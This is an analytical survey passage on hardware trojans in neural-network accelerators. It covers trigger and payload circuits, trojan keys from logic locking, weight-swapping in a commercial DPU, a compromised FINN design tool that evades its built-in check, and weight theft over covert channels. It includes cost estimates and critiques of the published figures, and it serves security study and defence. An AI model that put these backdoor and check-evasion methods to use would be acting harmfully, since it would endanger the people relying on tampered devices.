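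*LoneNeuron* adds a single neuron after the network's first layer. The neuron compares selected bits of that layer's output with a secret string, so different faint marks on a picture can activate it. Longer strings make accidental activation rarer. With 8 bits, about 39 of every 10,000 ordinary pictures matched, the rate expected by chance, and with 32 bits none did. JPEG compression usually destroyed the mark, but by repeatedly adding a mark and compressing the picture, the researchers found one that survived compression at 80% quality in more than 90% of cases.

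### What an added neuron costs in a circuit

In a streaming accelerator, where every layer has its own hardware, an added neuron needs its own arithmetic hardware. *hls4ml* (2021) describes a tool that turns trained networks into such circuits. One of its example networks recognises handwritten digits. It has 784 input pixels, 16 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, so it needs 784 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,704 multiplications. A seventeenth hidden neuron would add 784 + 10 = 794 multiplications, or 6.25%.

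A PoTrojan neuron can need less circuitry. With all trigger weights at 1, as in the tests, the circuit only has to add the pixels and compare the total with θ. Because T outputs either 0 or 1, each payload synapse adds a constant or does nothing. The three-neuron version can use the same total for both of its thresholds, so it needs only one more comparison and a gate to combine the results.

The counts below are for the published designs applied to the digit network, assuming a TrojanNet with one trigger for each of the ten digits. They exclude comparisons and activation functions.

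| Addition | Multiplications | Additions | Wires from the image, at 8 bits per pixel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary hidden neuron | 794 | 794 | 6,272 |
| PoTrojan neuron with trigger weights of 1 | 0 | 793 | 6,272 |
| TrojanNet, including the final combination | 420 | 410 | 128 |

TrojanNet has 42 neurons here but needs about half as many multiplications as one ordinary neuron that receives the whole image. The number of connections is therefore a better measure of overhead than the number of neurons. The single neuron in *LoneNeuron*, for example, added 5,267 weights to AlexNet.

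Several of these operations can share one multiplier. *N-TORC* (2025) explains that engineers can set a reuse factor R, so that each multiplier performs R multiplications in turn and the layer needs only 1/R as many multipliers as multiplications. With a reuse factor of 784, the hidden layer of the digit network has 16 multipliers, and an ordinary added neuron needs one more. If a single multiplier serves the whole layer, the attacker can either add a second one or let the layer take 6.25% longer, a delay that would be easy to measure.

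The same neuron would be a negligible addition to a large model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* that one multiply-and-add with a fixed 4-bit weight takes more than 200 transistors. A neuron with 2,880 incoming and 2,880 outgoing connections would need at least 1.15 million transistors. At the density they assume for a modern chip, these would occupy about 0.008 square millimetres, while their complete language model design covers 13,232 square millimetres on 16 chips.

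To save money, Liu, Chen and colleagues use the same transistors for every chip and store the weights in the upper layers of wiring. An attacker who can alter only that wiring can change the connections of existing neurons but cannot create new transistors, even if there is room for them. Taalas's chips may impose a similar limit, because only two of their layers vary from model to model.

The payload is easier to build than the trigger, especially in the last layer, where a payload synapse only has to add a constant to one logit. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) adds this kind of payload to streaming accelerators on an FPGA and activates it with a counter instead of a weighted sum. Across all variants tested, the trojan increased the number of lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic blocks, by at most 6.71% in a small digit classifier and 2.50% in a larger image classifier.

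### Engines without a place for a new neuron

A general-purpose engine uses the same arithmetic units for every layer, so the hardware has no fixed place for a new neuron. Warnecke and colleagues attacked the DPU, an accelerator that receives the commands and data for each layer from an outside processor. The DPU would calculate an extra neuron only if those commands included it, and the neuron's weights would have to come from memory, where an inspector could find them. Otherwise the attacker would have to build separate units that recognise the right layer and intervene at the right moment.

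Attackers therefore change something the engine already processes. Warnecke and colleagues' trojan replaces weights as they arrive, which leaves the number of neurons and the order of the calculation unchanged. Other designs alter the output of existing neurons, or check a few bits of their activations and then overwrite a result.

Some attacks, such as the one in *HAMLOCK*, instead assign a chosen neuron to a tampered unit. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses a manipulated compiler to do this in chips whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. The neuron is already part of the model, so the attacker adds only the trigger and payload circuitry around it. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) also avoids adding a complete neuron. It attacks a small language model on an FPGA using comparators and a circuit that overwrites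 selected values.

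## Software simulations: altering calculations inside the network

An attacker can also make some of the existing neurons give wrong outputs, without changing the number of neurons. Clements and Lao simulated this kind of trojan in June 2018. It stays inactive until the network receives one chosen picture. It then changes the outputs of a few neurons in a single layer, without altering the weights or the picture, and the later layers, working as designed, turn those outputs into a wrong prediction.

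The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong but a network misclassifies them. To make one, an attacker searches for a small pixel change that flips the prediction. Clements and Lao applied this search to a layer inside the network instead. They adapted a method that changes as few values as possible, because every value the trojan changes requires altered circuitry.

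### Finding the neurons to alter

The attacker starts by choosing a layer l. Let A be all the layers before it, B the layer itself and C all the layers after it, so that the whole network is F(x) = C(B(A(x))). For a trigger picture x̃, the attacker records two internal states:

Hₗ₋₁ = A(x̃) and Hₗ = B(Hₗ₋₁).

The trojan will recognise the picture by Hₗ₋₁, the activations that enter the layer, and it will change Hₗ, the activations that leave it. The attacker therefore looks for a perturbation p, a list with one number for each neuron in the layer, such that

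C(Hₗ + p) = ỹ,

where ỹ is the wrong class the attacker wants. This is a targeted attack. In an untargeted attack any wrong class will do, so C(Hₗ + p) only has to differ from C(Hₗ). Most of the numbers in p should be zero, because a zero means that the neuron can stay as it is.

The altered activations also have to be values that the circuit can produce. This means |hₙ + pₙ| ≤ T, where hₙ is the activation of neuron n, pₙ is the change added to it, and T is the largest absolute value allowed. For tanh, an activation function whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, T is 1.

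The attacker chooses which neurons to alter by calculating how a slight rise in each neuron's output would change each class's score. A saliency map combines these effects into one number per neuron. In a targeted attack, a neuron ranks high if raising its output would lower the current prediction's score, raise the target's score and lower the other classes' scores. In an untargeted attack, it ranks high if raising its output would lower the current prediction's score and raise any others. The attacker changes the highest-ranked neuron, recalculates the map and repeats this until the prediction changes, skipping any neuron that has reached its limit. Targeted attacks also use a second map to find neurons whose outputs should be lowered.

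Suppose a traffic-sign classifier's score for "stop" is 19 points above its score for "right of way". Raising neuron P's output by 1 narrows the gap by 4 points, and lowering neuron Q's output by 1 narrows it by 3. Without a limit on outputs, the attacker can raise P's from 7 to 12, which narrows the gap by 20 points and flips the prediction. If the circuit cannot represent anything above 10, raising P's output to 10 leaves a gap of 7 points, so the attacker must also lower Q's output by 3, altering two neurons instead of one.

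### How many neurons the attack changed

Clements and Lao tested the method on two seven-layer classifiers. One recognised handwritten digits from MNIST with over 99% accuracy, and the other sorted the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes with over 80% accuracy. They attacked every layer and averaged each result over at least 1,000 runs.

They reported the number of altered neurons as a percentage of each layer. The table converts these percentages into numbers of neurons for the tests that used an ordinary picture from the test set as the trigger. The networks in these tests used ReLU, which sets no upper limit on an activation.

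| Layer | MNIST: neurons in layer | Altered, targeted | Altered, untargeted | CIFAR-10: neurons in layer | Altered, targeted | Altered, untargeted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 15,680 | 28 | 27 | 28,800 | 98 | 81 |
| 2 | 31,360 | 19 | 25 | 50,176 | 266 | 216 |
| 3 | 11,760 | 16 | 5 | 18,432 | 98 | 66 |
| 4 | 15,680 | 14 | 20 | 2,048 | 14 | 9 |
| 5 | 5,880 | 23 | 2 | 1,024 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 150 | 3 | 1 | 180 | 4 | 1 |
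| 7 (output) | 10 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

In these tests, the attack produced the intended wrong answer for 97% to 100% of the trigger pictures. The percentages of neurons altered make the late layers look harder to attack than they are, because those layers have fewer neurons. In the CIFAR-10 network, the targeted attack altered three neurons in the output layer (29.3%) and 266 in layer 2 (0.53%).

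The paper's abstract mistakenly says that altering 0.03% of the neurons in layer 5 of the MNIST network is enough to obtain a specified class. The results table lists 0.03% (about 2 of 5,880 neurons) for the untargeted attack. Obtaining a specified class took 0.39% (about 23 neurons) with an ordinary picture as the trigger and 0.09% (about 5) with a random one.

The counts are of the neurons the search altered, and an attacker may need fewer. In the output layer, an attacker with no upper limit can get a chosen class by altering one neuron to raise that class's score, but the search altered two or three of the ten neurons on average. In layers 2 and 4 of the MNIST network, the search altered more neurons for the untargeted attack than for the targeted one, even though every targeted success is also an untargeted success. The second saliency map, which only the targeted search had, may explain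 this.

Pictures made of random pixels were usually easier to use as triggers than ordinary pictures. In layer 2 of the CIFAR-10 network, the targeted attack altered about 30 neurons for a random picture, compared with 266 for an ordinary one. But a random picture would look odd to anyone who saw it, so the attacker has to choose between a small payload and an inconspicuous trigger.

An upper limit on activations made the attack harder. When Clements and Lao tested random triggers on networks that used tanh, the number of altered neurons in layer 5 of the MNIST network rose from about 5 to 89. Some of the increase may come from using a differently trained network. Still, a quantised chip also limits how large a value can be, so the counts in the table could be too low for real hardware, depending on how far ordinary activations lie below that limit.

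The predictions for all the other test pictures stayed the same in every setting. This would be expected if the simulated trojan responded only to an exact copy of Hₗ₋₁, because another picture would have to produce the same activations to set it off. Clements and Lao write that a trigger circuit could also accept states that closely resemble the recorded one, but they do not specify how close the match should be. The number of accidental triggers would depend on that.

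### The cost of recognising the picture

Clements and Lao described possible circuits and drew simplified block diagrams of two, but did not synthesise any. In one version, a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two signals, selects the malicious output when the trigger is present. In another, the attacker modifies several multipliers so they give wrong products for the recorded activations.

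They expected existing detection methods, such as side-channel measurements, to miss the trojan because it alters so few neurons. But their count covers only the payload, and the trigger could be much larger. In the MNIST network, layer 4 has 15,680 neurons and a pooling step keeps the largest of every four outputs, so 3,920 activations enter layer 5. An exact comparison at 8 bits per activation would involve 31,360 bits, even though the payload may alter as few as two neurons. The attacker could choose to compare fewer activations, but then more pictures would match by accident.

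Only 150 activations enter the output layer, so both the trigger and the payload need the least circuitry there. Researchers who later built circuits also avoided comparing a whole layer. The counter that Ahmed and colleagues used as a trigger does not use the activations, and the trojan in *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* monitors a single neuron for a pattern of ten time steps. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* describes a trigger that only checks which activation is larger in each of a few selected pairs.

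Counting neurons also understates how much a trojan must do in image networks. The 5,880 neurons in layer 5 of the MNIST network come from 120 filters, each applied at 49 positions. Even a streaming chip may use the same gates for all 49 positions of a filter, so a trojan that alters one neuron would also have to keep track of the position.

The attack requires full knowledge of the trained model, and each trojan works for only one trigger picture. Clements and Lao give the example of an attacker who profits from the sale of a drug and tampers with a diagnostic device so that it misdiagnoses selected patients. The simulations did not test whether the trigger tolerates some variation in the picture. If it does not, the attacker would have to feed in a stored scan, as with PoTrojan.

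As a defence, Clements and Lao proposed training the network on adversarial examples before production. An attacker might have to alter many more neurons in a network that resists small disturbances, and a larger trojan would be easier to detect. They had not yet tested this.

### Altered operations and reduced confidence

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Network Operations*, focused on the activation function. For example, a tampered ReLU unit could pass on every positive sum correctly unless the trigger picture is present, and then output 9 instead of 2. They attacked all layers except the output layer, again using ordinary-looking triggers, with and without a target class. An attacker could replace their search with another method for making adversarial examples. In a general-purpose engine, where one activation unit serves many neurons, a trojan that could not pick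 out the right neuron would also disturb the others.

An attacker could also alter operations other than activation functions. Lee and colleagues cite trojans that change the connections between arithmetic units, disturb the clock so that those units do not finish in time, or modify activations on their way to external memory.

An attacker may also want to lower the network's confidence in a correct answer. Classifiers usually convert their logits into confidence percentages. If the logit is 8 for "stop", 3 for "right of way" and much lower for every other class, the confidence in "stop" is about 99%. If a trojan lowers the 8 to 3.5, the prediction is still "stop", but the confidence falls to 62%. A car that acts only on signs it recognises with at least 90% confidence would then ignore the sign. The attacker does not need to know what the classes mean, because the circuit only has to find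 the highest logit and reduce it.

Grailoo, Leier and Pagliarini, in *Hardware Trojans for Confidence Reduction and Misclassifications on Neural Networks*, designed eight trojans to reduce a network's confidence or make it misclassify inputs. None requires access to the model or tampering with the design software. On MNIST, the trojans had a 100% success rate for both purposes. On average, they added about 0.2% to the circuit's resources, 2% to its delay and 3% to its dynamic power, the power used when signals switch. Clements and Lao's first simulations lack such measurements of hardware overhead, but these cover only a network that reads digits. The researchers also applied a reverse-engineering technique to the netlists and found that the payloads of some trojans hardly changed the structure.

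### Logic locking

Clements and Lao doubted that hardware obfuscation, which hides a circuit's function from the factory, would do much to stop their trojan, because neural network operations are so regular. Later research found that one form of obfuscation, logic locking, could itself let an attacker create a trojan.

Designers use logic locking mainly to guard against overbuilding, in which a foundry makes more chips than the customer ordered and sells the rest. The designer adds gates that work correctly only with a secret key, a string of bits that the foundry never receives. After the chips come back, the designer connects each one to a tamper-proof memory that holds the key. The earliest schemes added XOR and XNOR gates to selected wires. Each gate inverts the signal on its wire unless it receives the right key bit.

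The locked circuit computes f′(i, k) for an input i and a key k, where f is the intended function. Under the definition used in *Late Breaking Results* (2024), the correct key k* gives f′(i, k*) = f(i) for every input, while an incorrect key gives a wrong output for at least one input. A chip with an incorrect key can therefore still give the right output almost always.

Designers have a reason to accept such keys. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2021) describes the SAT attack, in which a foundry recovers the key using a working chip bought on the open market. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, looks for an input on which two possible keys give different outputs. The foundry feeds this input to the working chip and discards every key that gives a different output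 from the chip's. After enough rounds, only keys that make the circuit work correctly remain.

If each wrong key causes an error on only one or a few inputs, each round eliminates few keys and the attack takes impractically long. Two well-known schemes, SARLock and Anti-SAT, work this way, but a wrong key then does little damage. In another scheme, the designer selects c input patterns to protect, each k bits long, and a wrong key corrupts a fraction c/2ᵏ of all inputs. If c is a power of two, the chance that the attack finds the key within q rounds is qc/2ᵏ, up to a maximum of 1. With k = 16 and one protected pattern, a wrong key corrupts one input in 65,536, and the attack has a 0.4% chance of finding the key within 256 rounds. With 256 patterns, a wrong key corrupts one input in 256, but the attack is certain to find the key within 256 rounds.

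Liu and colleagues proved that every locking scheme involves a trade-off between resisting the SAT attack and causing errors. They consider neural networks especially hard to protect because networks tolerate small errors, so a pirated accelerator might work well enough with a wrong key. They try to solve this with a scheme that concentrates errors on the inputs that matter most to the application.

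### A wrong key that acts as a trojan

*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical foundry that makes extra copies of a locked accelerator. It looks for a wrong key, called a trojan key, that causes errors on inputs the foundry chooses. The foundry then loads this key into the extra chips and sells them on the grey market. The attack adds no circuitry, so comparing the chip with the designer's layout would not reveal it. However, customers who buy from the designer get chips with the correct key.

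The trigger in this scenario is an entire class of inputs that the network already recognises, such as one person's face, because the foundry cannot retrain the model to respond to a sticker or a pair of sunglasses. The attacker needs a key that makes a locked neuron give a large error at the activation values typical of that class.

In the simulation, the lock acts on the neuron's output, which becomes

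x = g(f(s); k),

where s is the neuron's weighted sum plus its bias, f is the activation function, k is the key and g is the effect of the lock. With the correct key, g leaves the value unchanged. With a wrong key, it adds a large error to values within a small range, and the key determines where that range lies. Xu and colleagues gave pictures of the trigger class wrong labels and trained the network on them with all the weights frozen, so that the key was the only thing training could change.

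They used PyTorch, a machine learning library, to test a small network for MNIST and two networks for CIFAR-10, ResNet18 and ResNeXt29. Each had one locked hardware neuron, which performed the calculations for one randomly chosen neuron in the model. The table lists the changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Network | Trigger class | Change in trigger class | Average change in other classes | Largest fall in another class |
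|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small MNIST network | 1 | −37.4 | −3.1 | −22.0 |
| Small MNIST network | 6 | −41.9 | +0.1 | −7.4 |
| ResNet18 | 1 | −50.6 | −2.4 | −7.5 |
| ResNet18 | 6 | −65.0 | −1.5 | −4.9 |
| ResNeXt29 | 1 | −69.5 | −1.7 | −5.0 |
| ResNeXt29 | 6 | −78.6 | −1.7 | −5.9 |

For ResNeXt29, accuracy on the trigger class fell by 74 points on average. This damage would be noticeable in an ordinary test, because overall accuracy on ten equally common classes would fall by about 9 points. Clements and Lao's trojan, by contrast, changed no test predictions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger this broad is not very stealthy and suggest looking for keys that respond to rarer features.

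The attacker also had almost no control over which wrong answer the network gave, because the key determines when the error occurs but not how large it is. When the researchers tried to steer ResNet18 towards a particular class, the share of trigger pictures assigned to that class rose by only 1.15 percentage points on average, and in one of the four tests it fell slightly.

In many accelerators, one hardware neuron computes several of the model's neurons, so Xu and colleagues also tested a locked neuron that computed three and five. The results for ResNeXt29 stayed the same, but in the small MNIST network, using the locked neuron for two model neurons harmed the other classes more. A general-purpose engine may run thousands of neurons on each arithmetic unit, far more than these tests covered.

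The size of the simulated error is also uncertain. Clements and Lao's search altered dozens or hundreds of neurons in an early layer of their CIFAR-10 network to change one prediction, whereas Xu and colleagues spoiled the predictions for most of a class by altering a single randomly chosen neuron. That suggests a very large error, perhaps larger than an 8-bit activation could hold, but they describe it only as high. They also did not lock an actual circuit. In a real circuit, the key has a fixed number of bits, and the attacker can use only the errors that the designer's lock produces.

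## Trojans built as working circuits

A hardware trojan can act only on the signals that pass through its circuit, and it must detect its trigger before those signals move on, whereas a software simulation can change any value in a network at any moment. Since 2019, several research groups have designed trojans within these limits. Some checked their circuits with chip design software, and others ran them on an FPGA.

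### A trojan in the memory controller

In *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), Zhao, Hu and colleagues placed their trojan in the memory controller, the part of a chip that moves data to and from external memory. Designers often buy this part as an IP core. A typical accelerator has only 100 to 300 kilobytes of on-chip memory, so most weights, images and intermediate results pass through the controller. A dishonest vendor can therefore see and alter them without knowing anything about the model or the software that runs it.

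The trojan first has to find the input picture in this unlabelled traffic, and in AlexNet the picture makes up only 1.23% of the data. The trojan tracks the pattern of reads and writes, not their contents. An accelerator writes most of its results near the end of each layer, so a burst of writes marks a boundary between layers. The last layers of an image classifier usually read many weights and write few results, so an unusually high ratio of reads to writes signals that the network is about to finish and the chip will soon fetch a new picture.

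Recognising one particular picture is harder because the controller receives it in pieces of 8 by 8 pixels, after a camera has added noise and software has cropped and resized it. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, because many of its pieces look alike. The trojan converts each piece to black and white and uses the first one with a suitable share of black pixels as its reference. It then compares later pieces with the reference, pixel by pixel, and activates once it finds enough similar ones.

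In the tests, the trojan still recognised the fractal every time after the researchers blurred, resized, cropped or slightly rotated it. This clearly improves on triggers that need an exact copy of a file. But a fractal is conspicuous, and the researchers tested altered digital images, not a printed fractal held up to a camera.

Some of the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs tested set off the trojan by accident. The rate is 0.02%, or about 256 photographs, in the paper's results table, but 0.2% in its text. Even at the lower rate, a device that processes 30 images a second would set off the trojan about every three minutes. When the trojan used two reference pieces instead of one, none of the photographs triggered it.

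Once triggered, the trojan replaces some of the network's intermediate results with zeros as the controller writes them to memory. This takes one kind of extra gate at the controller's output and does not slow the chip. The network's accuracy fell by more than 90% when the zeros affected every convolutional layer, the type of layer that scans a picture for patterns. Inserting zeros does not let the attacker choose which wrong answer the network gives. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the trojan could allow this by replacing the input picture with another one, but they did not test the idea.

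The trojan occupies 798 square micrometres in a 28-nanometre process, which the researchers report as 0.088% of the memory controller's area. However, the controller's area, 0.904 square millimetres, comes from a simulation of a 22-nanometre process. The trojan would be smaller in that process too, so its true share is probably lower. More seriously, the researchers never ran the whole attack in one circuit. They synthesised the trojan for a chip but simulated the payload in PyTorch, so the evidence for the trigger's small size is stronger than the evidence for the complete attack.

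### A trojan that leaks the weights

A trojan can also steal a model instead of spoiling its answers. In *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*, Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues (2023) designed one for analog accelerators, which calculate with electric currents instead of binary numbers. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, and the current through each cell is the voltage multiplied by the conductance.

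The currents from all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire. With voltages of 0.1 and 0.2 volts and conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens, the total is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 microamperes, which is the neuron's weighted sum. A converter then turns this current into pulses, which are faster when the current is larger. Each pulse draws power, so the chip's power use contains information about the weights. Normally many converters run at once, which makes their signals hard to separate.

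When the input contains a certain trigger pattern of pixels, the trojan diverts the current away from every converter except one. The attacker then sends a picture that activates a single memory cell and measures the chip's power use with an oscilloscope. The attacker can estimate the weight in that cell by comparing the frequencies in the measurement with a library of reference signals. Repeating this for every cell recovers the network, and sending the trigger pattern again returns the chip to normal.

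To learn the weights, this attacker only needs to know the network's structure and buy one of the chips. Wu and colleagues tested the attack on a digit classifier with 400 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, 10 outputs and 41,000 weights. They simulated the circuit transistor by transistor in a 65-nanometre process, with added noise and manufacturing variation, but did not make a chip.

They report recovering more than 90% of the weights with each of four types of memory. The share depends on how finely the converter measures the current. With one memory type, it rose from 64.1% to 97.1% when the converter's resolution increased by two bits. But the attacker may not need every weight. With a 5-bit converter, the stolen copies' accuracy was within 2.65% of the originals' in the worst case, and some copies were slightly more accurate than the originals.

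The trigger looks less reliable. With a pattern of 50 to 75 bits, the trojan fired by accident once in 1,000 random test inputs. If ordinary pictures matched as often, a device processing 30 images a second would switch off neurons by accident about twice a minute. The trojan stays on until the pattern recurs, so the owner might notice a problem.

The attacker also needs physical access to the chip. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* describes a trojan that avoids this requirement by hiding the weights in a device's ordinary wireless transmissions. The 2025 study demonstrated the attack in hardware with four models. A second wireless device nearby picked up the transmissions and gradually reconstructed the weights. An attacker could use the stolen model to prepare a backdoor for a targeted trojan.

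### A dormant trojan in a commercial accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues built a trojan with empty storage that the attacker fills after the chip is in use, so the attacker doesn't need to know the model in advance. They put the trojan into the largest version of Xilinx's DPU accelerator, which they ran on a ZCU104 FPGA board. The model was their traffic-sign classifier, a variant of VGG-16.

The DPU has about 1.1 megabytes of its own memory, half of which holds weights, so it has to fetch the model from external memory in pieces. The trojan sits inside the load engine, the part that does this fetching. Because the load engine handles the weights before any calculation starts, the trojan can replace them without altering the arithmetic units.

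The trojan stores the malicious weights and the external memory addresses of the data they should replace. When the engine starts to fetch data from one of those addresses, the trojan passes most of the data on unchanged but replaces the targeted weights with the malicious ones.

To keep the circuit simple, the trojan replaces data in 16-byte blocks, even if only one weight in a block differs. The DPU uses 8-bit weights, so each block holds 16 of them. Changing 30 weights takes at most 30 blocks, or 480 bytes of storage, and less if some of the weights are in the same block.

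The trojan is meant to act only when the target model is running, but the circuit that the researchers built recognises the model by the addresses alone. It would presumably also alter any other model whose data happened to be at those addresses. An updated version of the target model would remain exposed if its weights stayed at the same addresses. Warnecke and colleagues point out that the owner could prevent the swap by changing the order in which the weights reach the accelerator, but this would not reveal the trojan.

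#### The second access

The attacker has to access the device a second time to program the trojan. Different people can do the two parts of the work, and the person who prepares the backdoor does not need to understand the circuit. An attacker could put the same dormant trojan into every car of a certain type and later program it in only a few chosen cars. In the others, the trojan would cause no wrong answers for anyone to discover.

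An attacker with this much access could often change the model file directly, so the trojan gives them little advantage unless the owner checks that file.

The prototype demonstrates only part of the second access. On an ASIC, the attacker would need a hidden way to write to the trojan's storage. Warnecke and colleagues left this out and loaded the malicious weights by updating the FPGA's configuration file, so their measurements do not include the circuitry for programming the trojan in the field. An attacker who can replace that file can also use it to add an entire trojan, without help from anyone in the supply chain.

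#### Results on the board

Quantisation alone lowered the clean model's accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%. The backdoored versions had about the same accuracy, around 94%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish them from the clean one. Before quantisation, changing seven weights was enough to give the backdoor a 90% success rate, but on the board the rate levelled off at about 83% after 40 weight changes.

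Warnecke and colleagues chose 30 changes as a compromise. With a pattern covering 6.25% of the picture, the trojan made the classifier mistake 78.15% of the stop signs for "right of way". A car's camera takes many successive pictures of a sign, so the attack might succeed even if some of them were classified correctly. But the researchers tested the board on a set of images, so their results don't show how a complete car would respond.

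The original DPU has 37,379 lookup tables and 90,309 flip-flops, which store one bit each. The trojan's overhead of 0.24% is therefore between 90 and 320 elements, depending on which kinds are counted.

The paper also describes the 30 changed weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, which overstates their share. The convolutional layers of VGG-16 alone have about 14.7 million parameters, so 30 weights are about 0.0002% of the model or less. The published figure fits the last layer, the only one the researchers altered. That layer connects 1,024 neurons to 43 traffic-sign classes, so it has 44,075 weights and biases. The researchers found that 43,739 of these could change during quantisation, and 30 is 0.069% of 43,739.

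### Why quantisation matters

Those 43,739 parameters come from a test of different ways to create the backdoor. An attacker who wants to change few weights can penalise changes during training. Warnecke and colleagues compared penalties on the number of changed weights, the total size of the changes, and the sum of their squares, along with an older method that uses no penalty. The table shows how many weights had to change for a 90% success rate before quantisation, and how many stored values differed after quantisation.

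| Trigger's share of the picture | No penalty, before / after | Penalty on number, before / after | Penalty on total size, before / after | Penalty on squares, before / after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00% | 1,339 / 1,339 | 139 / 43,739 | 617 / 617 | 813 / 813 |
| 2.25% | 1,092 / 1,092 | 13 / 43,739 | 80 / 80 | 202 / 202 |
| 4.00% | 87 / 87 | 3 / 43,739 | 63 / 63 | 74 / 74 |
| 6.25% | 60 / 60 | 2 / 43,739 | 7 / 7 | 12 / 12 |

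Penalising the number of changed weights looks best before quantisation, when the largest trigger needs only two changes. But this penalty does not limit the size of the changes, so training produces a few extreme weights, which disturb the quantisation of all the others.

Quantisation divides the range of a layer's weights into equal steps, so a single extreme weight makes every step wider. Suppose the weights run from −0.5 to 0.5 and the chip uses 8 bits, which gives 255 steps. A weight of 0.2 is then stored as step 178, counting from the bottom. If the attacker raises one weight to 3.5, the same 255 steps have to cover a range four times as wide, and the weight of 0.2 moves to step 44. The stored number changes, though it still represents roughly the same value, and the same happens to almost every other weight in the layer.

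After quantisation, a trojan that swaps stored weights would have to replace 43,739 of them instead of seven, which would take far more memory. Penalising the total size of the changes avoids this because it keeps the new weights within the old range. In a face-recognition model with 2,622 classes, the method with this penalty needed five changes both before and after quantisation, while the method without it needed four before and 10.6 million after.

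The table also shows why the trigger is fairly large. Even with the penalty on total size, a trigger covering 1% of the picture requires 617 changes instead of seven, so making the sticker on the sign less noticeable requires a larger trojan in the chip.

### A trojan inserted by the design tool

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed and colleagues attacked an accelerator through FINN, an open-source tool that converts a quantised network into a streaming circuit for an FPGA. A compromised copy of FINN adds the trojan as it generates the code for the last layer. The attacker could be a member of the development team or someone who controls part of the software environment, and does not need access to the model or its training data.

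The attacker does not need the model because the last layer always has one output per class. The trojan can raise the score of output 3 whatever class 3 means, but an attacker who wants a specific mistake would have to know which output to raise.

The trigger counts images. In periodic mode, the trojan alters every fifth result. In persistent mode, it alters every result from the fifth image on. There are three payloads: one adds 255 to the score of class 3, one subtracts 255 from it, and one swaps the scores of two classes. Combining the two modes with the three payloads gives six trojans, which the researchers tested on a PYNQ-Z1 FPGA board with two small networks.

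| Payload and trigger | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| No trojan | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raise class 3, periodic | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise class 3, persistent | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two classes, periodic | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two classes, persistent | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Lower class 3, periodic | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Lower class 3, persistent | 84.33% | 78.84% |

These figures are close to what simple arithmetic predicts. If the network always answers "3" and the ten digits are equally common, it will be right about 10% of the time. If it gives that answer for every fifth image, accuracy should be about 0.8 × 92.96% + 0.2 × 10% = 76.4%. The measured value was 76.20%, so the circuit evidently worked as designed.

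The tampered MNIST circuits processed up to 3.5% fewer images per second than the clean circuit. Their listed power use was slightly lower, which suggests that differences in how the software arranged the logic saved more power than the trojan used.

#### Would a longer test have caught it?

FINN can check a generated circuit by comparing its output with the original model's. But each check resets the circuit and runs only one input, so the trojan's counter never gets past the first image, however many times the check is repeated.

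An engineer could detect a trojan with a period of five by sending five images in a row without a reset and comparing all ten class scores with those from the original model. The fifth set of scores would differ in almost every case. Comparing only the predicted classes would take longer, because some payloads rarely change the prediction. Swapping two of ten equally common classes changes the prediction for about one in five of the images on which the payload is active, so in periodic mode a tester would need about 105 images for a 99% chance of seeing an error. Lowering the score of class 3 changes only about one in ten, which raises the number to about 220.

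An ordinary accuracy test on the board would also expose the most damaging versions. The claim that the trojan went undetected therefore applies only to FINN's built-in check. The mildest version, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.90 percentage points, might escape notice if nobody compared individual outputs.

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could choose a much longer period. At the speeds they measured, counting to one billion images would take the MNIST accelerator about 23 minutes and the CIFAR-10 accelerator nearly six days. Simulating that many images before building the circuit would be impractical. But the trojan keeps its count in ordinary registers, which lose their contents when the power goes off, so a long count might never reach the trigger on a device that its owner switches off every night.

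### Gradual damage and spiking networks

In *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues (2026) designed six trojans that gradually damage a network. They calculated how strongly each weight affects the output, and the trojans tamper with the most influential ones over time. They tested the trojans with LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on a Zybo Z7-20 FPGA board. Accuracy eventually fell to as little as 15.2%, a drop of up to 83.6 percentage points. A sudden fall would invite an investigation, but an owner might mistake the early stages of a gradual one for ageing hardware or a change in the input data. Running the same model on another computer for comparison would show that the chip was at fault.

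Researchers have also built a trojan for spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses called spikes. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* describes a circuit that forces one neuron to fire continuously once the trigger appears, including during all later inputs. The extra spikes spread through the network.

The researchers chose this payload after simulating two kinds of faulty neuron. In a network of 25,099 neurons that recognises hand gestures, silencing a single neuron caused at least one new error in 2,501 cases, while forcing one to fire continuously did so in 22,877. The damage also depends on which layer the neuron is in. In a digit classifier, the most damaging single-neuron fault in the second layer lowered accuracy by 0.61 percentage points, compared with 89.29 points in the fourth layer.

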